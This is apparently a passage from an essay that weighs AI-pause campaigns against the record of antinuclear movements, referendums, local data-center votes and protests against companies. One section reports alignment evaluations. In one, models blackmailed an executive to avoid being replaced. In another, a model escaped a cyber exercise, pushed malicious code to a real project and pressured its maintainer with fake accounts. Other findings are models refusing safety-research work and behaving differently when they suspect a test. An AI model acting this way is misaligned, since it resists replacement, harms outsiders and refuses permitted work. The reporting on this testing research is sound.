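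AI campaigners often make a similar argument, and it goes too far. Almost any powerful technology has some tiny chance of ending humanity, so people still need some idea of how large the chance is.

On November 20, 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). Two groups of researchers surveyed people before and after the broadcast and reached rather different conclusions.

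For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans around the film's broadcast that evening. They found that the film did not transform views of nuclear war or defense spending. Nor did they find a surge of activism in messages to Congress, the White House and antinuclear groups. The only surprise was a small patriotic rise in support for Reagan.

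Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed the same households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. After the film, people thought about nuclear war more, and more of them intended to help prevent it. But they also felt less able to make a difference and had less desire to survive a war. Many of these changes appeared even among people who hadn't watched, which the researchers attribute to the enormous publicity.

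The two studies are fairly easy to reconcile. A person can think about nuclear war more often without changing her mind about missiles. If the publicity had affected people before the broadcast, a survey that started the same evening would miss most of the effect. The two-week comparison could overstate the film's effect by picking up the effects of other news, such as the Soviet negotiators' walkout from the missile talks three days after the film.

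The intention to act may not have lasted, since people who feel powerless rarely keep going to meetings. The film also came late, as Powell notes that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982, the year of the Central Park rally. The film's most important viewer may have been Reagan, who saw it a month before it aired and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed."

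### Staged tests and a real target

AI researchers can't measure a takeover in advance either, so they stage situations in which a model has a chance to misbehave. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, many models working for a fictional company tried to blackmail an executive after reading company emails that showed he was planning to replace them and was having an affair.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models a more ordinary job, as coding assistants inside an AI lab, where they could have sabotaged safety research. The models could not reliably tell the test from real use. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help with some of the work. Far fewer people have heard of this reassuring result than of the blackmail. Campaigners who publicize only the alarming tests are being more selective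 than the St. Louis committee, which did not limit its published results to the teeth with the worst readings.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body where Souly works, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that involved retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The institute says no harm resulted.

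The incident was more like Castle Bravo than the tooth survey. The people running the test expected its effects to stay inside a boundary, but the effects spread beyond it. The same is true of the break-in at Hugging Face that month.

Skeptics can fairly object that the conditions were artificial. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the testers deliberately gave the models internet access, switched off the safeguards against hacking, and never told them to stay off the internet. The whole exercise was about hacking. The model may also have thought everyone it dealt with was part of the test, and in August AISI could not say how far the model believed the scenario was fictional.

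The institute's later experiments answer much of this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The researchers found similar behavior in models from other companies, although newer Claude models attacked less.

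"It thought it was a simulation" is a weak excuse, because a model that can reason its way to that belief could also do so outside a test. The objection about safeguards is stronger. Most users never get a model with its safeguards off, so the result of 9 out of 43 does not measure how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use.

In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Mythos 5, by contrast, used the idea of a simulation to justify attacking. A model's suspicion that it is in a test can make it look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so these results are much harder to interpret than strontium-90 in a tooth. AISI points out that testers have to find out whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, which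 is harder than finding out what it can do.

### What persuades people about AI

Several recent studies have tested which messages about AI are effective. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages on six themes, showed each person several sets of four, and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth out of six.

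This method only ranks messages against each other, so the extinction messages could have persuaded many people and still come last. The study did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed. Jobs were the winning theme, but people in focus groups rarely saw them as a reason for political action. They cared a lot about their jobs but thought it was up to them to retrain.

The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle with dangers that have no link to their own experience. They acknowledge having no direct evidence of this for AI. They think *The Day After* could work because every child learned about Hiroshima and millions of people still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for strontium-90, which was also outside people's experience until volunteers began collecting teeth to test for it.

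Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. In three experiments, 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction, and reading the catastrophe headlines did not reduce their worry about present harms. Campaigners focused on extinction and those focused on present harms can apparently march together without undermining each other.

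A longer presentation can change minds somewhat. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent among the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. But an audience that started with an average estimate near 50 percent is hardly typical, and the study had no comparison group.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides the most useful evidence for campaigners. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script. In July 2026, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as evidence that AI could be catastrophic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Most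 participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer sounded like fearmongering to them.

Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but gives no figures for it or for the number of participants. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, including an acknowledgment that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the break-in may not account for the whole effect. Still, the result fits an earlier AI Impacts study of about 500 people, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, in which the appeal to expert opinion did worse than every other argument.

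This seems to conflict with the tens of thousands of sign-ups that warnings from lab employees brought PauseAI in September 2026. But Jacob Coxon gave up a job to issue his warning, which makes it more believable than one from a chief executive who is still building the technology. A campaign can also gain many supporters from a message that has little effect on the average person. For example, 50,000 sign-ups would be a huge number for PauseAI but less than a tenth of a percent of the British population.

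Participants in the Engagious groups supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which may be the more important finding for policy. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, incident reports and a "kill switch," but not a pause. People can want those measures for many reasons, but it is harder to see why anyone who isn't afraid of more powerful models would want to halt their development.

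### Looking for an AI equivalent of fallout

Fallout was a by-product of the activity that campaigners wanted to stop, so every test added to it. Few AI harms share this feature. The table applies the same standard to some AI harms.

| Harm | How visible it is | What causes it | How to reduce it without slowing AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout, for comparison | Measured in milk and teeth | Every atmospheric test | Test underground |
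| Chatbots that harm children | Named victims and lawsuits | Use of existing models | Age limits and safer products |
| Lost jobs | Layoffs, though the cause is often unclear | Use of existing and future models | Retraining and compensation |
| Higher bills and noise from data centers | Obvious to neighbors | More computing power | Make companies pay, or build elsewhere |
| AI agents that attack outsiders during tests | Rare, and technical to explain | Development of more capable models | Better containment |

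Harm to children moves people most. Trippenbach and colleagues found that American searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

Jobs are more closely connected to more powerful models, and the issue may also appeal to both parties. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, observe that AI has not yet become a strongly polarizing issue despite its expected effects on work.

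Trippenbach and colleagues hope that victories on everyday harms will also help with catastrophic risks. For example, a scandal about chatbots and suicide could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help with both. They compare this to how separate worries about air, wildlife and energy merged into concern for "the environment." They also warn that reform could stop at age restrictions.

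The test ban partly supports both the hope and the warning. Wittner points out that détente and further treaties followed it, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the SALT agreements. But those treaties came years later, when most of the public had stopped paying attention, so it is hard to give the tooth survey much credit for them.

Attacks on outsiders most closely resemble fallout, because they come from the development of more capable models and affect people who never agreed to take part. Much as the St. Louis committee measured strontium, an independent group could try to count these attacks by running the same tests on every new model and publishing all the results. The count might well fall, as it did with the newer Claude models, and the group would have to publish that too.

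The obvious remedy, though, is to seal off the tests, and this has begun. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access. Both changes are sensible, and their effect is roughly the same as the 1963 treaty's effect on nuclear weapons. Fewer outsiders will get hurt, and developers will continue to build more powerful models where the public can't see it.

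Outsiders could detect underground nuclear tests with seismometers, but for AI they would have to rely on reports from inside the labs, and current laws leave gaps. California's SB 53, for example, counts a model's deception of its own developer as a reportable incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

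## Votes to halt a profitable technology: nuclear power and data centers

In 2026, voters in dozens of American towns decided how far to restrict data centers, which are harder to hide than training runs. Voters in several countries have made similar decisions about nuclear reactors since the 1970s. Unlike missiles, reactors had customers who used the power and investors who wanted to recoup their money. Votes on reactors are therefore the best evidence on whether people will give up a useful commercial technology because they think it is dangerous.

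### The nuclear votes

| Vote | Question | Result | Nearest accident | Legal force | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, June 1976 | Strict conditions on new and existing plants | Rejected, about 2 to 1 | Three Mile Island came almost three years later | Binding | The legislature passed a milder law |
| Six other US states, November 1976 | Similar conditions | All rejected | Over two years before Three Mile Island | Binding | Montana and Oregon voters approved limits on new plants in 1978 and 1980 |
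| Austria, November 1978 | Open the finished Zwentendorf plant | Rejected, 50.5 to 49.5 percent | Four months before Three Mile Island | Binding | Parliament banned nuclear power that December; the ban remains |
| Sweden, March 1980 | Three plans for an eventual phase-out | 58 percent for the two slower plans, 39 percent for closure within ten years | One year after Three Mile Island | Advisory | Parliament set a 2010 deadline, then dropped it; six reactors still run |
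| Italy, November 1987 | Repeal three laws that helped the nuclear industry | Approved, with 72 to 81 percent | 18 months after Chernobyl | Binding, but no question closed a plant | All plants closed by 1990 |
| Sacramento, June 1989 | Keep the Rancho Seco plant running | Rejected, 53 to 47 percent | Three years after Chernobyl | The utility's elected board followed it | Closed the next day for good |
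| Switzerland, September 1990 | Phase out nuclear power | Rejected, 53 to 47 percent | Four years after Chernobyl | Binding | Voters refused again in 2003 and 2016 |
| Switzerland, same day | No new plants for ten years | Approved, with 54.5 percent | Four years after Chernobyl | Binding | Expired in 2000; voters approved a new ban in 2017 |
| Italy, June 2011 | Repeal the law allowing new plants | Approved, with 94 percent | Three months after Fukushima | Binding | The government approved a bill for new reactors in 2025 |
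| Taiwan, November 2018 | Repeal the 2025 deadline for closing all plants | Approved, with 59 percent | Seven years after Fukushima | Binding | Reactors closed anyway as their licenses expired |
| Taiwan, December 2021 | Finish the Lungmen plant | Rejected, 53 to 47 percent | Ten years after Fukushima | Binding | Still unfinished |
| Taiwan, August 2025 | Restart the Maanshan plant | 74 percent in favor, but too few votes to pass | 14 years after Fukushima | Failed the legal threshold | The utility began preparing a restart plan |

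The Swiss votes of 1990 are the most informative because the same people answered two questions on the same day. About 47 percent voted to close the country's reactors, which supplied roughly two fifths of its electricity, and 54.5 percent voted to build no more for ten years. So about 7 percent of voters were willing to give up new reactors but not existing ones. The Swiss made the same distinction again in 2016 and 2017.

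Americans were also reluctant to close plants that worked. Maine voters refused to close the state's only reactor in 1980, 1982 and 1987, even though the first vote came after Three Mile Island and the last after Chernobyl. Oregon voters refused three times to close the Trojan plant. Its owner closed it soon after the third vote because of cracked steam tubes.

Rancho Seco was an exception, but its customers weren't giving up much. The plant had produced only about 40 percent of the electricity it was built to produce, and it had been shut for more than two years after a malfunction in 1985. Sacramento's utility was publicly owned, so voters were paying for the repairs. The utility could also buy power from neighboring utilities.

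Most of the places that gave up nuclear power altogether had generated little or no electricity from it. Austria had no reactors running and got most of its electricity from hydropower. Nuclear plants supplied less than 5 percent of Italy's electricity before Chernobyl, and Italy could import more from France, which generated it largely in reactors. Sweden kept its reactors, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity in 1980.

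Accidents helped opponents, most clearly in Italy, but they were neither necessary nor sufficient for a win. The Austrian vote came before any of the three famous accidents. It was also extremely close, decided by about 30,000 votes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than the reactor.

Countries usually hold a referendum only after opponents have become strong, so a list of referendums is not a random sample. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, finds a similar bias in the academic research. Scholars have mostly compared countries with strong antinuclear movements, such as Germany and Sweden, and neglected those with weak ones, such as Belgium and Canada. This makes it almost impossible to test how much a movement's strength matters.

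### California's conditional ban

Opponents of nuclear power in California lost the vote on Proposition 15 but still stopped new reactors. The measure would have forced existing plants to cut their output unless the industry accepted full liability for accidents and two thirds of the legislature agreed that the plants and their waste were safe. Days before the vote, the legislature passed a milder set of bills, and Governor Jerry Brown signed them. The bills left existing plants alone but barred new ones until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to permanently dispose of the most radioactive waste.

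The bills gave nervous voters a reason to reject Proposition 15 and may have helped defeat it. But the legislature would probably not have passed them without the threat of something stricter.

Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility, sued on the grounds that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. In 1983 the Supreme Court agreed with that principle but unanimously upheld California's law, because the state had given an economic reason for it. California argued that a reactor with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down early, and customers would have to cover the loss. The justices declined to investigate whether the state's real motive was safety.

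The United States still has no permanent repository for nuclear waste, so a condition that sounded temporary has kept new reactors out of California for fifty years. The Diablo Canyon plant, which was already under construction, opened in the mid-1980s and still runs.

A conditional pause on AI, like the one in this law, is likely to last if the industry cannot meet the condition by itself, though it may also outlast the danger. The legal argument could also help AI campaigners if Congress stops states from regulating the safety of AI models. A state could probably still restrict data centers because of their effect on electricity prices or water, unless the federal law forbade that too.

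### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

American reactor orders peaked in 1973, when the antinuclear movement was still fairly small, and utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered from 1975 to 1978. This is a reason to doubt that protest caused the decline of American nuclear power. Protesters and the nuclear industry both have an interest in saying it did, because that lets protesters claim a victory and gives the industry an excuse.

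Weak demand was a large part of the reason. Before the 1973 oil crisis, American electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year; afterwards it grew by closer to 3 percent. A utility that expected 7 percent growth would plan to nearly double its output in ten years. At 3 percent, it would need only 34 percent more, about a third of the increase it had planned.

High interest rates made reactors even more expensive because they took so long to build. Suppose a utility spends $200 million a year on a plant for ten years. At 5 percent interest, it owes about $2.5 billion when the plant is finished, and at 12 percent about $3.5 billion. A lawsuit that then delays the opening by two years adds about $260 million in interest at the lower rate and $900 million at the higher one.

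This is also why the effects of protest and cost can't be fully separated. Opponents who delayed a plant in 1980 did several times as much financial damage as they could have done when credit was cheap. After Three Mile Island, federal regulators began to require detailed evacuation plans, which gave opponents another opportunity. On Long Island, local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning for the Shoreham plant, which had cost more than $5 billion and never entered commercial service.

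Cost and demand seem to explain most of the decline, and protest probably made it faster and harder to reverse. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia faced relatively little protest, but they opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and the project cost around $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion. Defenders of nuclear power reply that safety rules the movement won raised the cost of every later plant. That is partly true, but it does not explain much of the delay and overspending at Vogtle, because the builders knew the rules when they started.

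### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Many governments have changed their minds about nuclear power. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and the Swiss government proposed lifting its ban on new plants that August. In January 2026 Japan restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the first run by the Fukushima plant's owner since the 2011 disaster. That same month, Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called his country's phase-out a serious strategic mistake.

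The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Its owner plans to reopen it to sell electricity to Microsoft for its data centers.

These reversals have mostly extended or revived reactors that still exist. Italy has had no nuclear power since 1990, although two governments wanted to bring it back, and Germany isn't rebuilding its plants. A halt to nuclear power becomes hard to undo once companies have dismantled the plants and the engineers have retired. An AI pause would be far easier to reverse, at least at first. OpenAI restarted its most advanced training in October 2026 after a pause of 11 days. Even after several years, a lab would still have its models and probably many of its researchers.

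### Did stopping reactors do harm?

Critics argue that the movement's victories killed people. For decades, when a reactor closed or never opened, coal plants often supplied the electricity instead, and air pollution from coal kills people even when the plants run normally. Austria, for example, built a coal plant at Dürnrohr, close to the idle reactor at Zwentendorf.

Germany is the best-studied case. In 2010 its government extended the lives of its reactors, which would have earned their owners an estimated €73 billion in extra profits. After the Fukushima accident, it reversed that decision within months. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in April 2023. It agreed to pay the companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. Evidently a rich democracy can shut down a very profitable industry, even without a referendum.

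In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of Germany's 2011 reactor closures. They used hourly data to model which power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and that the resulting air pollution killed about 1,100 more people a year. They put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, far more than even the highest estimates of what Germany saved by reducing accident risk and waste.

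Defenders of the phase-out correctly point out that German coal power fell by more than half between 2011 and 2024, as wind and solar grew. But this doesn't refute the estimate, which compares the actual Germany with one that kept its reactors and could have closed more coal plants sooner.

A better reply is that the same movement won the subsidies for wind and solar power. German purchases helped make solar panels cheap worldwide, so the movement may have reduced pollution overall even if the phase-out increased it. Germany could in principle have subsidized solar panels and kept its reactors, but the Social Democrats and Greens who passed the subsidies in 2000 also wanted the phase-out, and it isn't clear that anyone else would have passed the subsidies then.

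I find the criticism mostly convincing for reactors that were already running safely. It is weaker for the American plants that utilities canceled, since many of them would have been too expensive to finish anyway. For AI, it raises the question of what would replace the halted activity. For example, a town that refuses a data center may only send it to a place with dirtier electricity.

### Data centers on the ballot

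Voters have opposed data centers much more strongly than they opposed reactors. *The data center fight is going global* (Rogers 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, compared with 53 percent who opposed a nuclear power plant.

| Place | Date in 2026 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | April 7 | Voter approval for tax incentive districts above $10 million | Approved, with 66 percent |
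| Monterey Park, California | June 2 | Permanent ban on all data centers | Approved, with 88 percent |
| Ten cities and villages in Ohio | November 3 | Charter amendments against very large data centers | All approved |
| Harwood, North Dakota | November 3 | Extra reviews for large industrial projects | Rejected, with 76 percent against |

Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed the country's first referendum against data centers, according to *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026). The measure requires voters to approve the special tax districts that cities use to attract large developments. Its text, given in Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, does not mention data centers. The measure does not affect the city's existing data center project, which President Trump supported.

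Monterey Park went further, voting for Measure NDC, a permanent ban on data centers. The fight began with a plan to turn an obsolete office park into a data center, according to CoStar. The measure passed by 10,321 votes to 1,362, and only another vote by residents can reverse it, Fox Business reports in *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

By the day after the November election, Americans had voted on 47 local measures about data centers, and 46 of the results favored tighter controls (Ballotpedia figures in Greenwood 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Other counts differ slightly, but in all of them Harwood is the industry's only November win. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the November measures, and 77 percent of voters opposed data centers (Mahoney 2026, *Revolting Against Data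 Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Several of the Ohio measures won more than 70 percent of the vote (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

A 160-acre data center was already under construction in Harwood, a town of about 940 residents. Its opponents told Rogelberg that they had learned of the project only about three weeks before work began (*‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, 2026). But the proposal would not have affected that project, and the mayor objected to calling the result a vote on data centers, according to Greenwood's *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026). The same caution applies to some of the 46 defeats, because people who vote for a public hearing or a say over tax breaks have not necessarily voted for a ban.

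Local campaigns are also much easier to organize than statewide ones. Opponents of a $6 billion project in Wilmington, Ohio, needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a vote, while a proposal to ban large data centers throughout Ohio needed 413,487.

Most restrictions on data centers have come from officials rather than voters. Local governments passed 173 moratoria in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025 (Davis and Olson, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, 2026). States have been slower, and only 14 had considered a moratorium by June 2026 (Rockefeller Institute, *updates on the cloud more moratoriums on data centers*, 2026). Maine's legislature was the first to pass one, which would have lasted until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it.

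### Do local refusals slow AI?

Local moratoria have hardly slowed data center construction so far. In October, the research firm SemiAnalysis compared the moratoria with individual projects. Of about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity in areas with moratoria, it expected delays to only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. That is about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts the firm expected to open in 2027.

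Most of the moratoria cover the wrong site, permit or period. Boise, for example, adopted one a week after the election, but nobody had applied to build a very large data center there. The Memphis city council split evenly on an 18-month pause and then passed a 135-day one, which a project that doesn't need its next permit for six months can wait out.

Shortages of power and equipment seem to matter more. *The US data center boom isn’t dying* (Business Report, 2026) reports that another research firm, SynMax, expects new data center capacity only in the low 20s of gigawatts in 2027, because so many projects had not begun clearing land by August. The gap between the two forecasts is about 15 gigawatts, more than six times the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the moratoria to delay. If construction falls short, campaigners will probably claim credit, but the effect of protest will be as hard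 to separate from other causes as it was with reactors.

State governments could do much more. Texas stopped issuing certain environmental permits to data centers in September 2026, and Oregon did something similar in October. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, calls a long freeze in Texas the biggest risk to the firm's forecast. Texas accounts for nearly 30 percent of the 62 gigawatts SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028, most of which builders have not yet started.

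The analysts wrote just before the election, and the candidate they considered worse for the industry, Gina Hinojosa, won. The governor-elect had called for a moratorium until the legislature passes new rules. The analysts estimate that waiting for the legislative session to end would extend the freeze to about eight months, and that waiting for new rules to take effect could extend it to almost a year. Incoming governors in Georgia and Maine also favor a pause. But a legislature can meet the Texas conditions in a single session, unlike California's condition on nuclear waste. Once it does, developers can pay for grid upgrades or change their cooling systems and start building again.

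A delay in one state does not necessarily slow AI overall. Models can be trained far from their users, so a company can move a large project wherever land and power are available. CoStar reports that some builders changed their investment plans after the Monterey Park vote. Developers have many alternatives, since 539 sites were planned in the continental United States in October and another 181 were under construction.

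Moving a data center project to another site still causes delays. New York's pause on some environmental permits delayed nearly a gigawatt of capacity, and finding a new site with enough electricity can take years. If several large states refused data centers at the same time, companies would begin to run out of other sites and would have to use less computing power or build more abroad. Even then, they could reserve their computing power for training and give customers less. A shortage of data centers would therefore probably slow AI somewhat, but it would be a poorly targeted way to slow training, the most dangerous part.

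### Who pays, and who keeps the product

People who live near a data center bear most of its local burdens, such as noise and demand on the water supply, and may pay more for electricity. They may get some tax revenue, but most of the benefits go to investors and to users elsewhere. A town can therefore have good reason to refuse a data center even if its residents favor AI. Mahoney reports that companies are more likely to build data centers in communities of color, and traces much of the current opposition to Black-led groups in Memphis that fought Elon Musk's xAI.

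An AI pause, by contrast, would benefit everyone, while most of the losses would fall on investors and the users of future models. A vote against a data center is therefore weak evidence of support for a pause. Rogers's organization, Social Change Lab, tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 people. Environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, and extinction came last, as it did in the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues.

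Voters would also have more to lose in a vote on AI itself than they did in votes on nuclear power. In 1976 reactors supplied about 9 percent of American electricity, but customers couldn't tell which of their electricity came from reactors. By October 2025, according to OpenAI, 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and they would notice if it disappeared.

Local bans on data centers don't cut residents off from AI. When Austrians refused to open the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, they gave up all the electricity it would have produced. But an AI model is a file, so a company can train it in Texas and run copies in Ohio or Finland. Monterey Park residents voted against data centers by almost eight to one, and they can still use ChatGPT. If the ban had cut them off, the vote would surely have been much closer.

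Measures like these only cover data centers, so they can't establish whether voters would accept limits on AI itself. A referendum on a pause would have to cover the models. If people treat AI as the Swiss treated reactors, campaigners should promise to leave existing models alone and ask voters to forgo more powerful ones.

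## Protesting companies instead of governments

Campaigners who can't get a law or a referendum can still put pressure on companies. Opponents of nuclear power did this for decades, and American utilities never finished about half the reactors they proposed. AI campaigners now march on labs, block their doors, boycott their products and sue them. This has had much less effect so far, partly because a lab is harder to delay than a reactor and partly because its rivals would continue if it stopped.

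### How protest costs a company money

Protest may influence even a company that doesn't care what protesters think. It can delay a project, add legal bills, drive away customers, make lenders and shareholders nervous, or lead employees to quit.

Delay did the most damage to reactor projects because interest kept building up on the money utilities had borrowed. If a utility owes $1 billion at 10 percent annual interest on a half-built plant, a one-year delay adds $100 million to the debt, or about $270,000 a day.

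This applies only partly to an AI company. A half-built data center also runs up interest, and chips lose value quickly. If a company spends $10 billion on chips that will last five years, each year they sit idle wastes about $2 billion. But protesters outside an office don't idle the chips, because training happens in data centers that may be hundreds of miles away. A company whose next model is late can also use its chips to serve customers with the current one. An AI company worries about delay mainly because a rival could overtake it, which a utility with a local monopoly didn't have to consider.

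Employees may matter more in AI than they did in nuclear power. In February 1976, three engineers resigned from General Electric's nuclear division and campaigned for California's Proposition 15. They got a lot of attention, but the measure lost badly. The resignations from AI labs in 2026 brought campaigners far more supporters. The labs also compete fiercely for a small number of researchers.

### The occupation of Seabrook

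The best-known American protest against a utility took place at Seabrook, New Hampshire. The state's largest utility, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, wanted to build two reactors there, on a salt marsh near a crowded beach resort. Seabrook's residents voted against the plant in March 1976, but the vote was only advisory, and federal regulators issued a construction permit that summer.

A handful of activists founded the Clamshell Alliance at a backyard picnic that year. They toured New Hampshire for ten days with a horse-drawn wagon and a puppet show about nuclear power. On August 1, a small group walked onto the site and planted maple saplings, sunflowers and corn, and police arrested 18 of them. Paul Gunter, one of the founders, coauthored Waging Nonviolence's *Ukrainians took to the streets to avert a nuclear disaster*, which recounts the campaign from the protesters' side.

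The following spring, about 2,000 people marched onto the site. All had trained in nonviolence and belonged to affinity groups, small teams whose members looked after one another. Police arrested more than 1,400. Many refused to pay bail unless the state released everyone, so the state held them in National Guard armories and jails for up to two weeks. There they held workshops on nuclear power and planned further protests. The detention kept Seabrook in the national news for far longer than the occupation had lasted.

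The alliance made decisions by consensus, so a single group that strongly objected could block a plan. This helped keep the 1977 occupation peaceful, because nobody had to follow a plan they had objected to. But it also made the alliance very slow. In 1978, the alliance was planning another occupation for June when the state's attorney general offered to allow a legal rally on the site if everyone left afterwards. The offer had a deadline. Many local members wanted to accept, but others, especially in Boston, wanted to go ahead with the occupation. The leaders accepted without waiting for all the local groups to agree.

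About 20,000 people came to the rally, ten times as many as had joined the occupation, but the alliance never recovered from the argument. Some members who had wanted to occupy the site formed a separate group and in October 1979 tried to force their way in. Police drove them back, and construction continued.

### What delayed the plant

The 1977 occupation cost the utility a few days. Other opponents cost it years, mostly in hearings and in disputes about money.

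Residents' groups had been challenging the Seabrook plant's permits since before the Clamshell Alliance existed. Regulators suspended construction in 1977 and again in 1978 over disputes about its cooling system, which would discharge warm water into the ocean. Also in 1978, New Hampshire's governor lost reelection after defending a charge that made customers pay for the plant before it produced any electricity. His successor signed a law against such charges, which forced the utility to borrow even more.

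The utility abandoned the second reactor in 1984 and finished the first in 1986. The new federal evacuation rules covered everyone within about ten miles, including people in Massachusetts. Governor Michael Dukakis refused to take part in the planning, so the finished reactor sat idle while the interest mounted. The utility filed for bankruptcy in January 1988. Waging Nonviolence reports that the project bankrupted four New England electric companies. The reactor opened in 1990 and still runs today. It cost about $6.5 billion, compared with an original estimate of around $1 billion for both reactors.

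The opponents stopped one of the two reactors, though probably mostly because of lawyers, ratepayers and high interest rates. The occupation may have helped indirectly by making Seabrook so famous that a governor could gain politically by opposing it. But Dukakis announced his refusal five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and the explosion alone might have been enough to persuade him.

American law gave opponents unusually many chances to interfere. Piazza and Perretti (2019), in *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism*, point out that private companies owned almost all American reactors and that licensing involved public hearings before several rival authorities. In France, where the state controlled the industry and licensing was centralized, opponents had far fewer chances. AI campaigners have no license to challenge, so they can't use the approach that hurt Seabrook's owners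 most. This gives them a reason to want a licensing law even if the first version is weak, because once companies have to apply for permission in public, opponents can challenge every application.

### Two studies of reactor protests

Utilities canceled about half of their reactors, so opponents of a reactor had roughly an even chance of seeing it canceled even if their protests had no effect. One success is therefore weak evidence that protest works. Comparing many protests to see which did better is more useful.

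Piazza and Wang (2020), in *Claim Specialization, Tactical Diversity and the Protest Environment*, studied protests against nuclear reactors that American utilities planned between 1960 and 1995. They found that protests were more likely to succeed when protesters made claims specific to the target and used more varied tactics. The benefit of specific claims depended on whether other groups were protesting nearby about something else.

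A specific safety claim helped opponents stop a planned reactor at Bodega Bay, California. Pacific Gas and Electric announced the reactor in 1958, and a small group of residents objected at first that it would spoil the view. They then turned to safety, and geologists found a fault running through the site, which lay close to the San Andreas Fault. Even a supporter of nuclear power could accept that as an argument against this particular reactor. The company abandoned the project in 1964.

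An AI lab is a less specific target than a reactor on an earthquake fault. The demand to "stop building superintelligence" applies equally to every leading lab. A complaint that one company removed a safeguard or broke a published promise would apply only to that company and be easier for it to fix. The study's result suggests that such complaints should succeed more often, though they would achieve less.

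Piazza and Perretti found that local antinuclear protest increased after a utility canceled a reactor. When a utility finished one, protest against nuclear power declined and people mobilized more for other causes. This suggests that winning motivates campaigners to seek another win, and that they may stay active even after a loss.

This seems to conflict with what happened after the test ban, when the movement shrank. A likely reason for the difference is that the treaty removed the harm people had noticed, whereas canceling a reactor left plenty of others to oppose. Cancellations and protests may also have increased for the same reasons, since the accident at Three Mile Island encouraged both. If a victory does attract more protest, though, companies have a reason to refuse even demands they could easily meet, because giving in would lead to more demands.

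### General Electric and the bomb

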